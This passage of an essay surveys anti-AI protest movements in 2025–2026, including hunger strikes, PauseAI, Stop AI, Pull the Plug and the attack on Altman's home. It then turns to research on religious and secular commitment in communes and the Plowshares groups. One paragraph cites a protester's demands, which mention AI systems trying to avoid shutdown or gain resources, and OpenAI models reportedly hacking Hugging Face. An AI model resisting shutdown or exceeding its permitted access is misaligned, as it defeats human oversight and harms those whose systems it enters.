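The hunger strikes needed even fewer people than the blockades. On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He demanded that the company stop its race towards general intelligence. He also wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to the technology's development. He took only vitamins and electrolytes. After 30 days, with no reply from Amodei, he stopped because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down.

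A few days after Reichstadter began his strike, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker who had worked in AI safety research, began a similar one outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked for less than Reichstadter had. He wanted DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing more advanced models if its rivals did the same. DeepMind could have agreed without giving up anything immediately, but it did not. The London strikes ended before Reichstadter's. Several technology and business publications covered the three men, but they won no concessions.

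Reichstadter co-founded Stop AI, but sources disagree about whether he was fasting as a member. Morgan writes that he had left in August 2025 after internal disputes and was acting independently by early 2026. Levy counts the hunger strike among Stop AI's actions, and Gazetteer SF described Reichstadter in June 2026 as currently affiliated with the group. He may have left the organisation but kept protesting beside its members, one of whom was his co-defendant, or he may have rejoined.

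Stop AI, the older group founded by Reichstadter and Kirchner, is also easily confused with Stop the AI Race, a separate group that Trazzi went on to organise. Stop the AI Race brought nearly 200 people to Anthropic's offices in March 2026, according to Futurism. Some of them belonged to other groups, including PauseAI.

The next striker outside Anthropic was Elliot Callender, 22. Headlines on 27 November 2026, including *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026), put him on his third day, but he had begun on 23 November. He posted his first daily update that day and called Thanksgiving, 26 November, day four. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) likewise counts 2 December as his tenth day.

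Callender wanted Anthropic to give up recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better version of itself, which then does the same. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) explains that Anthropic had recently told investors its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against such self-improvement. Like Stop AI, Callender could therefore point to the company's own warnings.

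TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he published eight conditions and promised to end his hunger strike if any one of them was met. Anthropic could halt all AI research and training and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Governments could ratify a treaty that halted AI development, or California or the federal government could use executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement in the United States. Anthropic could also put a warning on all its products, headed "AI might kill everyone". It would explain why AI systems with very different goals might all try to gain resources or avoid being shut down, and would mention an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

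The warning was the only one of these demands that Anthropic could plausibly grant by itself. Customers would learn something like what the company had already told investors, but the research would not slow. Callender planned to take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic agreed.

His other four conditions concerned his own position. He would stop if his health fell below limits he had set, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions. He would also stop if he found a better use for his time, such as research on improving human thinking. Martin Newell of Christian Climate Action said that he and his colleagues had reasons to act besides thinking they could win. Callender, by contrast, seems to have judged the fast by whether it was the best use of his time. That makes it easier for him to stop before he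 is seriously hurt, but it gives him less reason to persist if the strike achieves nothing.

Callender said he could fast for 40 days or more and that this would be "bad press for Anthropic". Gandhi, who allowed people to fast only against those with whom they had a close relationship, would have called that coercion.

A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him on the second day for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, several other people sat down with him at a table laid with empty plates. Thanksgiving dinner is one of the few rituals that most Americans share whatever their religion, so passersby could understand what was missing. Sitting at the table also gave people who were unwilling to starve for weeks a way to support him.

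Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the strike. On 2 December Callender was still outside its headquarters.

### Other arrests in 2026

On 19 November 2026, four days before Callender began, Anthropic's shares started trading in the largest public offering on record. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, and police arrested about four of them for blocking the doors, including Reichstadter. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, describes the crowd chanting "Stop AI!" as police dragged one person away. The crowd was several times larger than those at Stop AI's press conferences, though it had shrunk considerably by the time of the arrests.

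The protest also included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). A former employee can give a protest credibility with outsiders that most activists cannot, because he knows the work and has given up a job over it.

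Police in New York arrested at least four more people that day for trying to block the entrance to the Nasdaq building in Times Square. The organisers belonged to a different campaign, Stop Funding Billionaires. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* that they were mainly worried that workers' pension funds would lose money when an AI bubble burst, and that they also objected to military uses of Anthropic's technology. They had the same target as the protesters in San Francisco, but their objections did not depend on believing that AI might cause human extinction.

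On 10 August, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before they were removed, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). Futurism, a technology news site, published the article, and no major newspaper appears to have confirmed the arrests.

Police have also arrested people at protests against data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies depend on. Wilkins (2026), in *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*, describes ordinary people across the United States who risked arrest to oppose data centres in their own communities. Like the people of Seabrook who fought the nuclear power station, they were already neighbours when they began protesting.

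## PauseAI and the lawful marches against AI

PauseAI is older and far larger than Stop AI, whose founders met there. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023. He took the name from a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The institute is now PauseAI's largest funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

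PauseAI wants a treaty that would stop all countries from developing AI beyond the current state of the art until researchers had shown how to make it safe. An international agency would decide when work could resume. PauseAI thinks governments could enforce this because only a few companies make the advanced chips such systems need. Stop AI demands a permanent ban.

PauseAI is a federation of national groups. PauseAI Global funds new groups at first, and they then raise their own money. PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year to run in early 2026, and PauseAI Global had agreed to fund it only until the middle of that year. PauseAI US is independent of the others. Its director, Holly Elmore, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare.

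### Why PauseAI stays within the law

PauseAI's rules forbid violence and lawbreaking, and it asks people to read its code of conduct before coming to a demonstration. The organisers got police permission before its volunteers gathered outside the European Parliament in February 2026, and PauseAI told everyone it invited that they had it. Elmore says she kicked Stop AI's two founders out of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. She is happy to moralise and confront people, but she told Goldman that she wants "democratic change through democratic means".

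PauseAI UK also has practical reasons to keep its protests lawful. Many of its members had never campaigned before, and it hopes to attract more people like them, who might stay away if they expected arrests. It also wants politicians to trust it. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking promises about safety. That December it helped arrange a debate in Parliament, and one MP, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment it had proposed to a cybersecurity bill. But only two MPs and one member of the House of Lords came to a film screening it held in Parliament.

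ACT UP's experience suggests that a movement can break the law and still have access to officials. Its treatment activists negotiated with government scientists while other members were being dragged out of buildings, and the threat of more protests probably helped the negotiators. Unlike them, PauseAI has no knowledge to offer politicians that they could not get from a university, so it may have more to lose by annoying them.

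*the case for civil disobedience for the ai movement*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that PauseAI is wrong to refuse civil disobedience. It discusses strikes, sit-ins and the occupation of German coal mines by the climate group Ende Gelände. Critics can object that climate change is already doing damage, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that these activists fear. The essay responds by citing a 2021 survey of 44 researchers who worked on reducing existential risk from AI. Their median estimate of the risk was 32.5 per cent, but answers ranged from 2 to 98 per cent. People who choose to work on a danger are likely to think it serious, and such a wide range does little to help outsiders decide whom to believe.

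Extinction Rebellion offers better evidence for the essay's conclusion, since its roadblocks in April 2019 appear to have made the British public more worried about the environment. Wynd Kaufmyn's week in jail also brought Stop AI more publicity than its lawful press conferences had. But Rawls thought that people should break the law only after ordinary political appeals had failed, and PauseAI's appeals in Britain have had some success. An activist who expects a catastrophe within two years can reply that she has no time to find out whether the appeals will fully succeed.

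### How many people came

PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two participants. Alistair Stewart organised it, and Joseph Miller, who now directs the group, joined him, according to Miller's account in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). By the spring of 2025, PauseAI UK had never drawn 50 people to a protest.

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI joined Pull the Plug, a new British campaign, for a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people. In *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the news site Transformer, which covers AI, estimated 300 at the peak and also gave Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. Both numbers could be right, since people came and went. A volunteer who described the day in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST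 THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands", which is hard to reconcile with either.

In March, nearly 200 people joined Stop the AI Race's protest in San Francisco and went from Anthropic's offices to those of OpenAI and xAI. Michaël Trazzi, an organiser, called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, Futurism reported.

PauseAI's support grew much faster in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned the public about the danger. Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at the company, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). News of AI agents hacking companies came out around the same time. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. The group held a protest outside Downing Street on 15 September.

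In November the activists turned their attention to the American and Chinese governments, whose leaders were due to meet at a summit in China. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA* advertised a march on 14 November from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one, with others in San Francisco, New York and Washington on the same day. On 21 November, about 1,000 people attended what PauseAI called its largest rally, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), a trade news article that does not name the city.

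### Does attendance double every seven months?

Early in 2026 PauseAI UK claimed that attendance at its protests was doubling roughly every seven months. The group expects people to become more worried as AI improves, and sees its job as organising them. If the November rally took place in London, its attendance can be used to test the claimed growth rate, because the rally came about 8.7 months after the February march.

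The doubling time is the number of months between two protests divided by the number of times the crowd doubled. It depends on how one counts the 300 people at the February protest. PauseAI UK thought that it and Pull the Plug had each brought roughly half of them, so its own share was around 150.

| February crowd | Doubling time, if 1,000 came in November | November crowd, if numbers doubled every seven months |
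|---|---|---|
| 150 (PauseAI's share) | 3.2 months | about 360 |
| 300 (at the peak) | 5.0 months | about 710 |
| 500 (over the whole day) | 8.7 months | about 1,190 |

Attendance clearly grew, but these numbers cannot establish a rate. Two counts will always fit some exponential curve, and the earlier protests were so small that a few friends could change the result. Miller has said that nobody should take the seven-month figure as precise. He also said that a protest in February 2025 was unusually small because he had been busy and put less work into it. His explanation weakens the theory that progress in AI drives attendance, since the work one organiser puts in evidently matters too.

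PauseAI UK has imagined a march of a million people that forces the prime minister to open negotiations. Growing to that size from 1,000 would take ten more doublings, or until September 2032 if each took seven months. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer, thinks AI could wipe out humanity within two years. At the same growth rate, the crowd would have reached about 11,000 after two years. PauseAI UK argues that a serious but survivable AI disaster would bring people out much faster. The events of September give this some support, although only a small fraction of the people who signed up can have attended the rally in November.

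### Conferences, placards and local groups

PauseAI had far fewer committed members than sign-ups. In early 2026 the British group had about 20 volunteers who did more than three hours of behind-the-scenes work a month, and perhaps 100 who would reliably come when asked. It hoped to have 10,000 one day.

The federation brings its most active volunteers together at training conferences called PauseCons. About 60 people came to the first, in London in June 2025. At the second, in Brussels in February 2026, volunteers learned about campaign strategy and made placards. They then held a conference inside the European Parliament and demonstrated outside it around a large black box, which represented AI systems that nobody understands.

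PauseAI US held its own PauseCon in Washington in April 2026, with volunteers from as far away as Alaska. At least sixty people took part, making signs, practising lobbying and meeting congressional staff in small groups. Organisers from around the country exchanged methods. One had gone to a music festival to talk to people in the queue, and another had politely pestered his representative's office for weeks until he persuaded the staff. They also held a protest with speeches at the Capitol. One participant noticed that passers-by paid little attention to the protest, but thought it had made those present feel like people who stand up and speak together.

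These conferences serve some of the same purpose as the Clamshell Alliance's nonviolence training, since volunteers prepare together for something that frightens them and then do it. But meeting a congressional aide carries no risk of jail, so PauseAI's members have not had to learn how much they would endure for one another. They need fewer lawyers and less bail money than Stop AI does, but they have also been through fewer hardships together.

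Local groups and social events keep people in touch between conferences. PauseAI US wanted to grow from about 30 local groups to 75 during 2026, and PauseAI UK uses an online platform to give volunteers tasks. Protesters at one demonstration joked about the risk with a wheel of fortune labelled "Wheel of P(doom)", which had a segment that read "We're OK". P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

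There is no documented link between PauseAI and the Secular Solstice, a winter gathering with songs and speeches held by the rationalist community, whose members have worried about AI for many years. Some people probably take part in both, but PauseAI does not appear to have organised a Solstice or used Solstice songs at a protest.

Losing her religion is part of why Rehman volunteers. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes how Rehman, after losing her faith, became preoccupied with the thought that everyone she loved had only one life. She began studying biology alongside astrophysics, hoping to extend human life. When she decided that AI might kill everyone first, she put her degree on hold to work on that instead. She has handed out leaflets, given talks and helped to organise an emergency protest after Coxon's resignation. She cries about the threat a few times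 a week, "because obviously I love everyone". A Christian like Sue Parfitt can believe that her effort has value even if it fails. Rehman told Huck that she thinks there is still time to change course, but that hope will be harder to keep if the companies carry on.

### Pull the Plug

Harry Atkinson, who used to work in the film industry, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. Published accounts of the launch do not mention Roger Hallam, the Extinction Rebellion co-founder who planned its mass arrests. The group calls itself nonviolent in its *About Us* and says it opposes undemocratic control of AI by big companies, not AI itself.

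Its complaints are broader than PauseAI's and include misinformation, surveillance, the use of artists' work without permission, and the land, water and electricity that data centres consume. People can already see most of these, so a picture-book illustrator who worries about her income can join a march without believing a forecast about superintelligence. One illustrator spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything" for the February march.

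Campaigners against AI's present harms and campaigners against extinction have often distrusted each other, partly because the first group suspects that talk of extinction distracts from people AI is already hurting. Lurken told Transformer that nobody has to choose between the two concerns. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the marchers that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI development should slow down. Such unity is possible on a march, where people can carry different placards. It would be harder to maintain if a government offered to regulate data centres but let research continue, because Pull the Plug's supporters might celebrate while PauseAI's did not.

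Pull the Plug wants the government to set up citizens' assemblies on AI and to be bound by their decisions. Extinction Rebellion made a similar demand about the climate, and the volunteer who wrote about the February march thought all three of its demands could be applied to AI. With an assembly, activists again don't have to agree on a policy, but PauseAI cannot leave the outcome open, because randomly chosen citizens might decide against a pause.

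After the February march, people gathered in St George the Martyr, a church in central London, to share hot food and talk about their hopes and fears for AI, as Pull The Plug's *March Against The Machines* had invited them to do. Even a secular campaign against AI found a congregation's building useful. The gathering was a people's assembly, open to anyone who turned up. It can help marchers get to know one another, but it cannot represent the country as a citizens' assembly chosen by lot might.

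Pull the Plug's second march, on 5 December 2026, went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Mills names Extinction Rebellion as a co-organiser and reports that the police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026), in Socialist Worker, gives a fuller account and also puts the crowd in the hundreds. The newspaper openly supported the protest, but its reporter interviewed people there. The march's broader message therefore did not obviously draw a bigger crowd than PauseAI's rally two weeks earlier.

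The broader message did bring different people, including two groups with a particular site to defend. Thirty-five people came by coach from north Devon, where a company wants to build a huge data centre near Great Torrington. After a severe drought, one of them, a farmer and local councillor named Cheryl, worried about how much water it would use. Speakers from east London opposed another data centre planned for Brick Lane, in an area short of housing.

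According to its *Let People Control AI*, Pull the Plug prepared for the march with an evening of placard-making and free food, and scheduled another assembly for afterwards to discuss the results of a citizens' assembly on AI. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* offered people a place in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs, so they could march beside people they already had something in common with.

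Religious groups also took part. Green Christian's *March Against The Machines* (2026) invited the group's supporters to join and pointed them to Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, on protecting human beings in an age of AI. It asked anyone willing to carry the group's banner to contact Ruth Jarman, the veteran of Christian Climate Action. As in Extinction Rebellion, believers could take part for religious reasons without the campaign requiring everyone to share them.

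### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The man accused of the attack, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Elmore was flying to Washington for PauseAI's lobbying and demonstration, and reporters were already asking her about Moreno-Gama when she landed.

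Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In December 2025 he wrote there that "we are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". PauseAI said none of his messages explicitly called for violence. He had also joined Stop AI's online forum, where he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it told him firmly that it would, and that he stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Stop AI added that it had removed both of its founders in 2025, including Sam Kirchner, who allegedly assaulted its leader that November.

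Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, thinks the activists bear some responsibility. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even when nobody calls for violence. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to understand how soon humanity might die out. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but argues that someone who believes extinction is imminent may find violence reasonable. She sees the lockdown of OpenAI's offices over Kirchner the previous November as a warning.

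Elmore replied that PauseAI had always been clear in its opposition to violence and that it vets its volunteers. She said Moreno-Gama had used a worldwide server, separate from the channels of PauseAI US, and had never held any role. She thinks the public will learn to distinguish peaceful activists from isolated attackers. Her reply answers the suggestion that PauseAI was involved, but Weiss-Blatt was mostly talking about people on the edges of a movement, and vetting volunteers does not cover them.

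Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, answered more directly. She said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack, but that it made their work more important, because they give people "something other than violence to do". People can read about extinction without protest groups, and the heads of the AI companies have warned of it too. If Sizemore is right, banning the groups would leave frightened people just as frightened, with less to do about it. However, Moreno-Gama had found two such groups, and if the accusations are true, neither gave him enough reason to stay peaceful.

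Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping together people who want to destroy technology and people who want to regulate it. He cited the Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers who objected to how employers were introducing machines. In his account, they turned to violence after nobody listened. He therefore recommends engaging with groups such as PauseAI, and thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on their existence.

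Researchers cannot tell from one attack whether the rhetoric or the neglect of activists' concerns does more to cause violence. They would need to compare people who heard the same warnings and behaved differently. If the warnings are true, proof that they sometimes provoke violence would not show that activists should stop giving them. It would be a reason for activists to avoid precise dates they cannot defend and to tell frightened people about lawful ways to act.

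Stop AI's forum also shows the limits of a rule against discussing violence. The group's firm answer kept such talk off the forum, but it ended the group's only contact with Moreno-Gama, who was asking about violence. When Kirchner became dangerous, people who had lived and worked with him noticed and called the police, but neither group's account suggests that anyone there had ever met Moreno-Gama.

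## Whether secular rituals and commitments hold people as religious ones do

The history of a single movement cannot show whether its believers would have given up without their faith. A few researchers have therefore compared religious and secular groups, looking at how long communes lasted, how close people felt after a service, and what happened when activists in less religious countries copied a Catholic form of protest.

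### How long communes lasted

Americans founded many communes in the nineteenth century. Members usually shared property and work, so any of them could eat the common food without helping to produce it. A commune would fail if too many members did this, so its survival is a rough measure of their solidarity.

In 2000 the anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 communes. Secular ones, many of them inspired by socialists such as Robert Owen and Charles Fourier, were up to four times as likely as religious ones to dissolve in any year. After twenty years, 39 per cent of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones.

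Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, examined whether communes' rules explained why religious communes outlasted secular ones. They collected historical records of what 83 communes demanded of their members, such as fasting, celibacy, giving up possessions and avoiding outsiders. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many of these requirements as secular ones. The more a religious commune demanded, the longer it tended to last, but strict rules made no difference to how long secular communes survived. Once the researchers controlled for the number of requirements, religious ideology no longer predicted survival by itself.

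Sosis and Bressler tested the theory of costly signalling, which says that a sacrifice can show commitment because an uncommitted person would not think it worth making. Suppose that each month in a commune is worth one unit to a member. A committed worker plans to stay for twelve months, while a freeloader plans to leave after three. If newcomers must make a sacrifice equal to five units, the worker still gains seven and the freeloader loses two, so only the worker has a reason to join. A sacrifice of two units would let both in, and a sacrifice of fifteen would keep both out.

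This does not explain why strict rules failed to help secular communes. *Why aren't we all hutterites?* (Sosis, 2003) suggests that believers can bear the short-term burden of ritual because performing it strengthens their beliefs, which in turn make it feel lighter. In the paper's example, a believer who felt only a third of the burden would experience a sacrifice of fifteen units as five and join gladly. A religious commune could therefore demand enough to deter almost any freeloader without losing its own members, whereas a secular commune with the same rules would drive away the people it wanted.

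Sosis also drew on the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who thought religious rituals produce stronger commitment because they rest on statements that nobody can test. Members of a socialist commune can see whether sharing everything makes them better off, and if it doesn't, they have a reason to stop making sacrifices for it. Gandhi's promise of certain victory to the pure in heart was also untestable, so a defeat could not disprove it.

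Other theories also predict that demanding groups will last. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that strict rules make life outside the group less attractive. A person who has given up drinking and dancing has fewer ways to spend an evening outside the congregation, so she puts more into it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks sacrifices mainly persuade onlookers. A child who sees adults suffer for a belief concludes that they are sincere and is more likely to adopt the belief. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who studied utopian communities in the 1960s, thought people who had given up a great deal for a group wanted it to succeed so that their sacrifice would not be wasted.

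The records of defunct communes cannot separate these explanations, and they may mislead in other ways. A commune that lasted fifty years had more time to add rules and left more documents recording them. Some of the longest-lived religious communes, such as Zoar in Ohio and Amana in Iowa, also began with German immigrants who already knew one another, while Owen's followers at New Harmony, in Indiana, were largely strangers. Shared language and old friendships may account for some of religion's apparent advantage.

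Sosis and the economist Bradley Ruffle later ran an experiment on religious and secular kibbutzim in Israel. They paired anonymous members of the same kibbutz and offered each pair 100 shekels. Each person decided privately how much to take. If their requests totaled more than 100, neither got anything. Otherwise the researchers increased the remainder by half and divided it between them, so taking less meant trusting the other person. Men on religious kibbutzim took less than women there, and the men who went to communal prayer most often took the least. On secular kibbutzim, men and women took similar amounts.

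Observant Jewish men are expected to pray together three times a day, while women carry out many of their religious duties at home. The women presumably believed in God as much as the men did, so the result suggests that praying together matters more than believing. Alternatively, cooperative men may simply go to prayers more often.

### Church without God

Two comedians, Sanderson Jones and Pippa Evans, started the Sunday Assembly in London in January 2013 to offer something like church to people of any belief or none. The congregation sings pop songs instead of hymns, and instead of a sermon it hears a talk on a subject such as local plants or gender equality. Because the meetings closely imitate church services, researchers can compare the two with God as the main difference.

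Charles, van Mulukom and colleagues (2021), in *United on Sunday*, questioned 49 people at four British Assemblies before and after a meeting. They asked how connected people felt to the others there, how much they liked and trusted them, and how much they had in common with them. They asked the same questions of 50 people at four churches, which they chose because the congregations were similar in size and education.

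At the Assemblies, the average rating of how close people felt to one another rose from 4.27 to 4.96 on a scale from one to seven. The effect size was 0.51 by the more cautious of two calculations and 0.84 by the other, where zero means no change and one is the maximum. Churchgoers felt closer to one another than people at the Assemblies did, both before and after their services, but the rise in their ratings was not significantly different.

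The lack of a significant difference does not show that the two kinds of service worked equally well. If they had, a gap as large as the one Charles and colleagues found would have occurred by chance about one time in twenty. The sample was also too small to detect a modest difference. Some people were attending an Assembly for the first time, and those who began with low scores gained most, so Assembly participants had more room to improve. They were also much younger, averaging 40 years old, compared with 58 in the churches.

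Improved mood was the best predictor of growing closer at an Assembly, apart from a low starting score. People who felt connected to something bigger than themselves also gained more, but people who called themselves religious or spiritual did not gain more than others. This fits Durkheim's view that the shared activity itself bonds people. The researchers did not compare Assemblies with other enjoyable gatherings, such as concerts or pub quizzes, so they cannot say whether a ritual bonds people more than those do. They also measured feelings a few minutes after the singing stopped, so the results do not show whether people would later make sacrifices for one another, such as paying bail.

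The Sunday Assembly has had trouble keeping people long-term. According to its *Learn About Us*, almost 200 people came to the first meeting and 300 to the second. Josh Bullock, who studied the movement for a doctoral thesis, writes that more than 70 congregations opened. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Sunday Assembly Timeline* reports that monthly attendance fell from about 5,000 in 2016 to about 3,500 in 2018, and that chapters fell from 70 to about 40 over three years. Several members of the New York board had already left because they wanted a more openly atheist group. The organisation now claims just over 20 chapters, and its list, *Find Your Assembly*, marks some as dormant.

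The Anglican vicar David Goodhew, in *Why Atheism Kills Community*, blames this decline on the lack of a theology. He argues that a congregation needs a reason for people to belong together, a way to forgive them and some hope beyond death, and that cheerful songs do not help much when life goes badly. He also thinks it matters that churches have seasons of fasting as well as feasting. ACT UP's political funerals are a counterexample to part of this argument, since unbelievers used them to face death together. But the Assembly's upbeat meetings gave members less practice at doing so.

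British churches have lost people too. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that between 2017 and 2025 weekly attendance fell from 18 to 9 per cent among people aged 70 and over, and from 9 to 5 per cent among those aged 35 to 54. The Sunday Assembly's decline began before the pandemic and looks steeper, but the Assembly is a young organisation whose founders have moved on, and many new churches close as well. Its American branch points out that it lacks churches' "centuries of cultural, financial, and societal investment" (Sunday Assembly).

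Some secular congregations have lasted much longer. Felix Adler founded the first Ethical Society in New York in 1876, and Ritter (2019), in *Response to The Atlantic article on secular churches*, describes these societies as "in effect, churches without god". They have their own clergy. The sociologist Jacqui Frost notes in an article published by Purdue University that humanist and ethical groups also offer ceremonies for births, weddings and funerals. Their survival shows that a congregation can outlive its founders without a god, though these groups do not require members to go to prison for a cause.

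### Plowshares in America and Sweden

Members of the Plowshares movement, Christian activists who hammer on weapons, go to prison for their actions. The movement began in the United States in 1980, when eight people damaged nuclear missile parts at a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania, poured their own blood on documents and knelt to pray. They received sentences of five to ten years. By 2008 Americans had carried out about fifty such actions.

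*Strategic Changes and Cultural Adaptations* (Nepstad and Vinthagen, 2008) compares the American movement with those it inspired in Sweden and Britain. Sharon Nepstad, a sociologist, spent three years observing activists and interviewed 35 of them. Stellan Vinthagen co-founded the Swedish movement and had been an activist for nearly fifteen years. He had access to its minutes and newsletters, but he was also writing about his own movement's failure.

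The Americans shared a faith and much else. In Nepstad's survey, 96.7 per cent believed in God and two-thirds were Catholic. Nearly 60 per cent had lived in a Catholic Worker community for at least a year. The brothers Philip and Daniel Berrigan, both priests who had gone to prison for destroying draft files during the Vietnam War, had so much authority that the movement did not need a formal way to choose leaders. Activists at Jonah House, a community in Baltimore, pooled their money and lived in voluntary poverty. When Elizabeth McAlister, Philip Berrigan's wife, went to prison in the 1980s, he and the rest of the household looked after the couple's three children. Regular retreats connected communities along the East Coast.

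Per Herngren, a Swede who had joined an American action in 1984, took the idea home. He and other organisers dropped most of the religion because few Swedes went to church, and justified their actions with Thoreau, Gandhi and international law. They also gave up pouring blood, partly because one group had found that pig's blood excited the guard dogs. But they kept the American structure. In 1989 they founded a community called Omega, and by the early 1990s between 50 and 60 people had moved there or nearby. The "Faith and Resistance" retreats became "Hope and Resistance" retreats, with workshops on prison, parenting, juggling and salsa.

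Omega fell apart over personal conflicts and disagreements about its purpose. The activists also held summer camps beside military sites and gradually asked participants for more commitment. About 200 people came in 1992, when they could stay for a day. The following year organisers required at least a week, and 60 came. In 1995 participants had to stay three weeks and be ready for direct action, and 25 came. Many activists then wanted an ordinary membership organisation, which attracted 150 to 200 people. Its members argued over whether talking to the arms manufacturer Bofors was a betrayal and whether a few strong personalities were making the decisions. They suspended the organisation in 2000.

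Sweden differed from America in more than religion, so its experience can't establish that shared houses and retreats need a shared faith to work. Swedes were used to joining associations, paying a fee and receiving a newsletter, and they had no Protestant tradition of monastic life. Because of the welfare state, Omega had little of the work among poor people that occupied American communities. The Swedes also tried to make every decision together, while the Americans deferred to the Berrigans.

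Hasse Leander, a Swedish activist, wrote that American activists left the results of their protests to God, while most Swedes protested this way because they thought it worked. Sacrifice did not necessarily bind the Swedes to the cause. One activist told Nepstad that people who had served a sentence were more likely to drop out because they felt they had done their part, which is the opposite of what Kanter's theory predicts.

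### Trident Ploughshares

Nepstad and Vinthagen compared two Plowshares groups formed by British activists. The "orthodox" group kept the Catholic symbols, the damage to weapons and the long prison sentences, but it never had a lasting residential community like Jonah House. A Catholic Worker community in Liverpool collapsed after a couple of years, and the one in London was a discussion group whose members lived apart. The orthodox activists carried out only four actions in a decade. They shared the Americans' faith, so faith alone was not enough to produce a large, lasting movement.

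Angie Zelter, who founded the other group, had been tried in 1996 with three women who smashed a fighter plane due to be sold to Indonesia. They argued necessity. The women had left a video in the factory showing their earlier lawful attempts to stop the sale, and the police seized it, so the jury could see it as evidence. The jury acquitted all four. Zelter concluded that activists could win, and that more people would join if they did not face years in prison.

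Zelter's group, Trident Ploughshares, borrowed an idea from the Committee of 100 and asked for at least 100 people to commit to direct action against Britain's nuclear submarines. Christians, pagans, atheists and others took part. Most blocked roads or cut fences, and a typical penalty was a £50 fine. Everyone joined an affinity group of three to fifteen people, and each group sent representatives to a meeting twice a year. Zelter and six colleagues had written these rules before they recruited anyone, and they told newcomers that the structure was not open to debate.

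In August 1998, police made more than 100 arrests at the Faslane submarine base in Scotland. By the time of Nepstad and Vinthagen's article, the group reported 2,240 arrests, and a year-long blockade of Faslane had led to another 1,150. Like the Swedish organisation, the group had members with very different beliefs, but it avoided the same quarrels. Nepstad and Vinthagen think this was partly because members had fewer decisions to make together and spent less time with people outside their own small groups. Frequent contact can bind people who agree about what they are doing, but it gives them more chances to quarrel when they disagree.

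| Group | Common faith | Shared houses | Usual penalty | Record by 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Plowshares | Yes | Yes | Prison, often for years | About 50 actions since 1980 |
| Swedish Plowshares | No | Yes, at first | Prison, usually for less time | Collapsed in 2000 |
| British "orthodox" group | Yes | Few, and short-lived | Prison, for months or longer | Four actions in a decade |
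| Trident Ploughshares | No | No | Often a small fine | Thousands of arrests since 1998 |

Trident Ploughshares shows that a movement of mixed beliefs can keep breaking the law for at least a decade. It is weaker evidence that such a movement can persuade people to accept years in prison, because it rarely asked them to. Only the Americans sustained that sacrifice, and they had both a common faith and communities to support it. Four groups are far too few to separate the effects of faith and community. Nepstad (2008) also studied Plowshares groups in Germany, the Netherlands and Australia, where resistance was intermittent.

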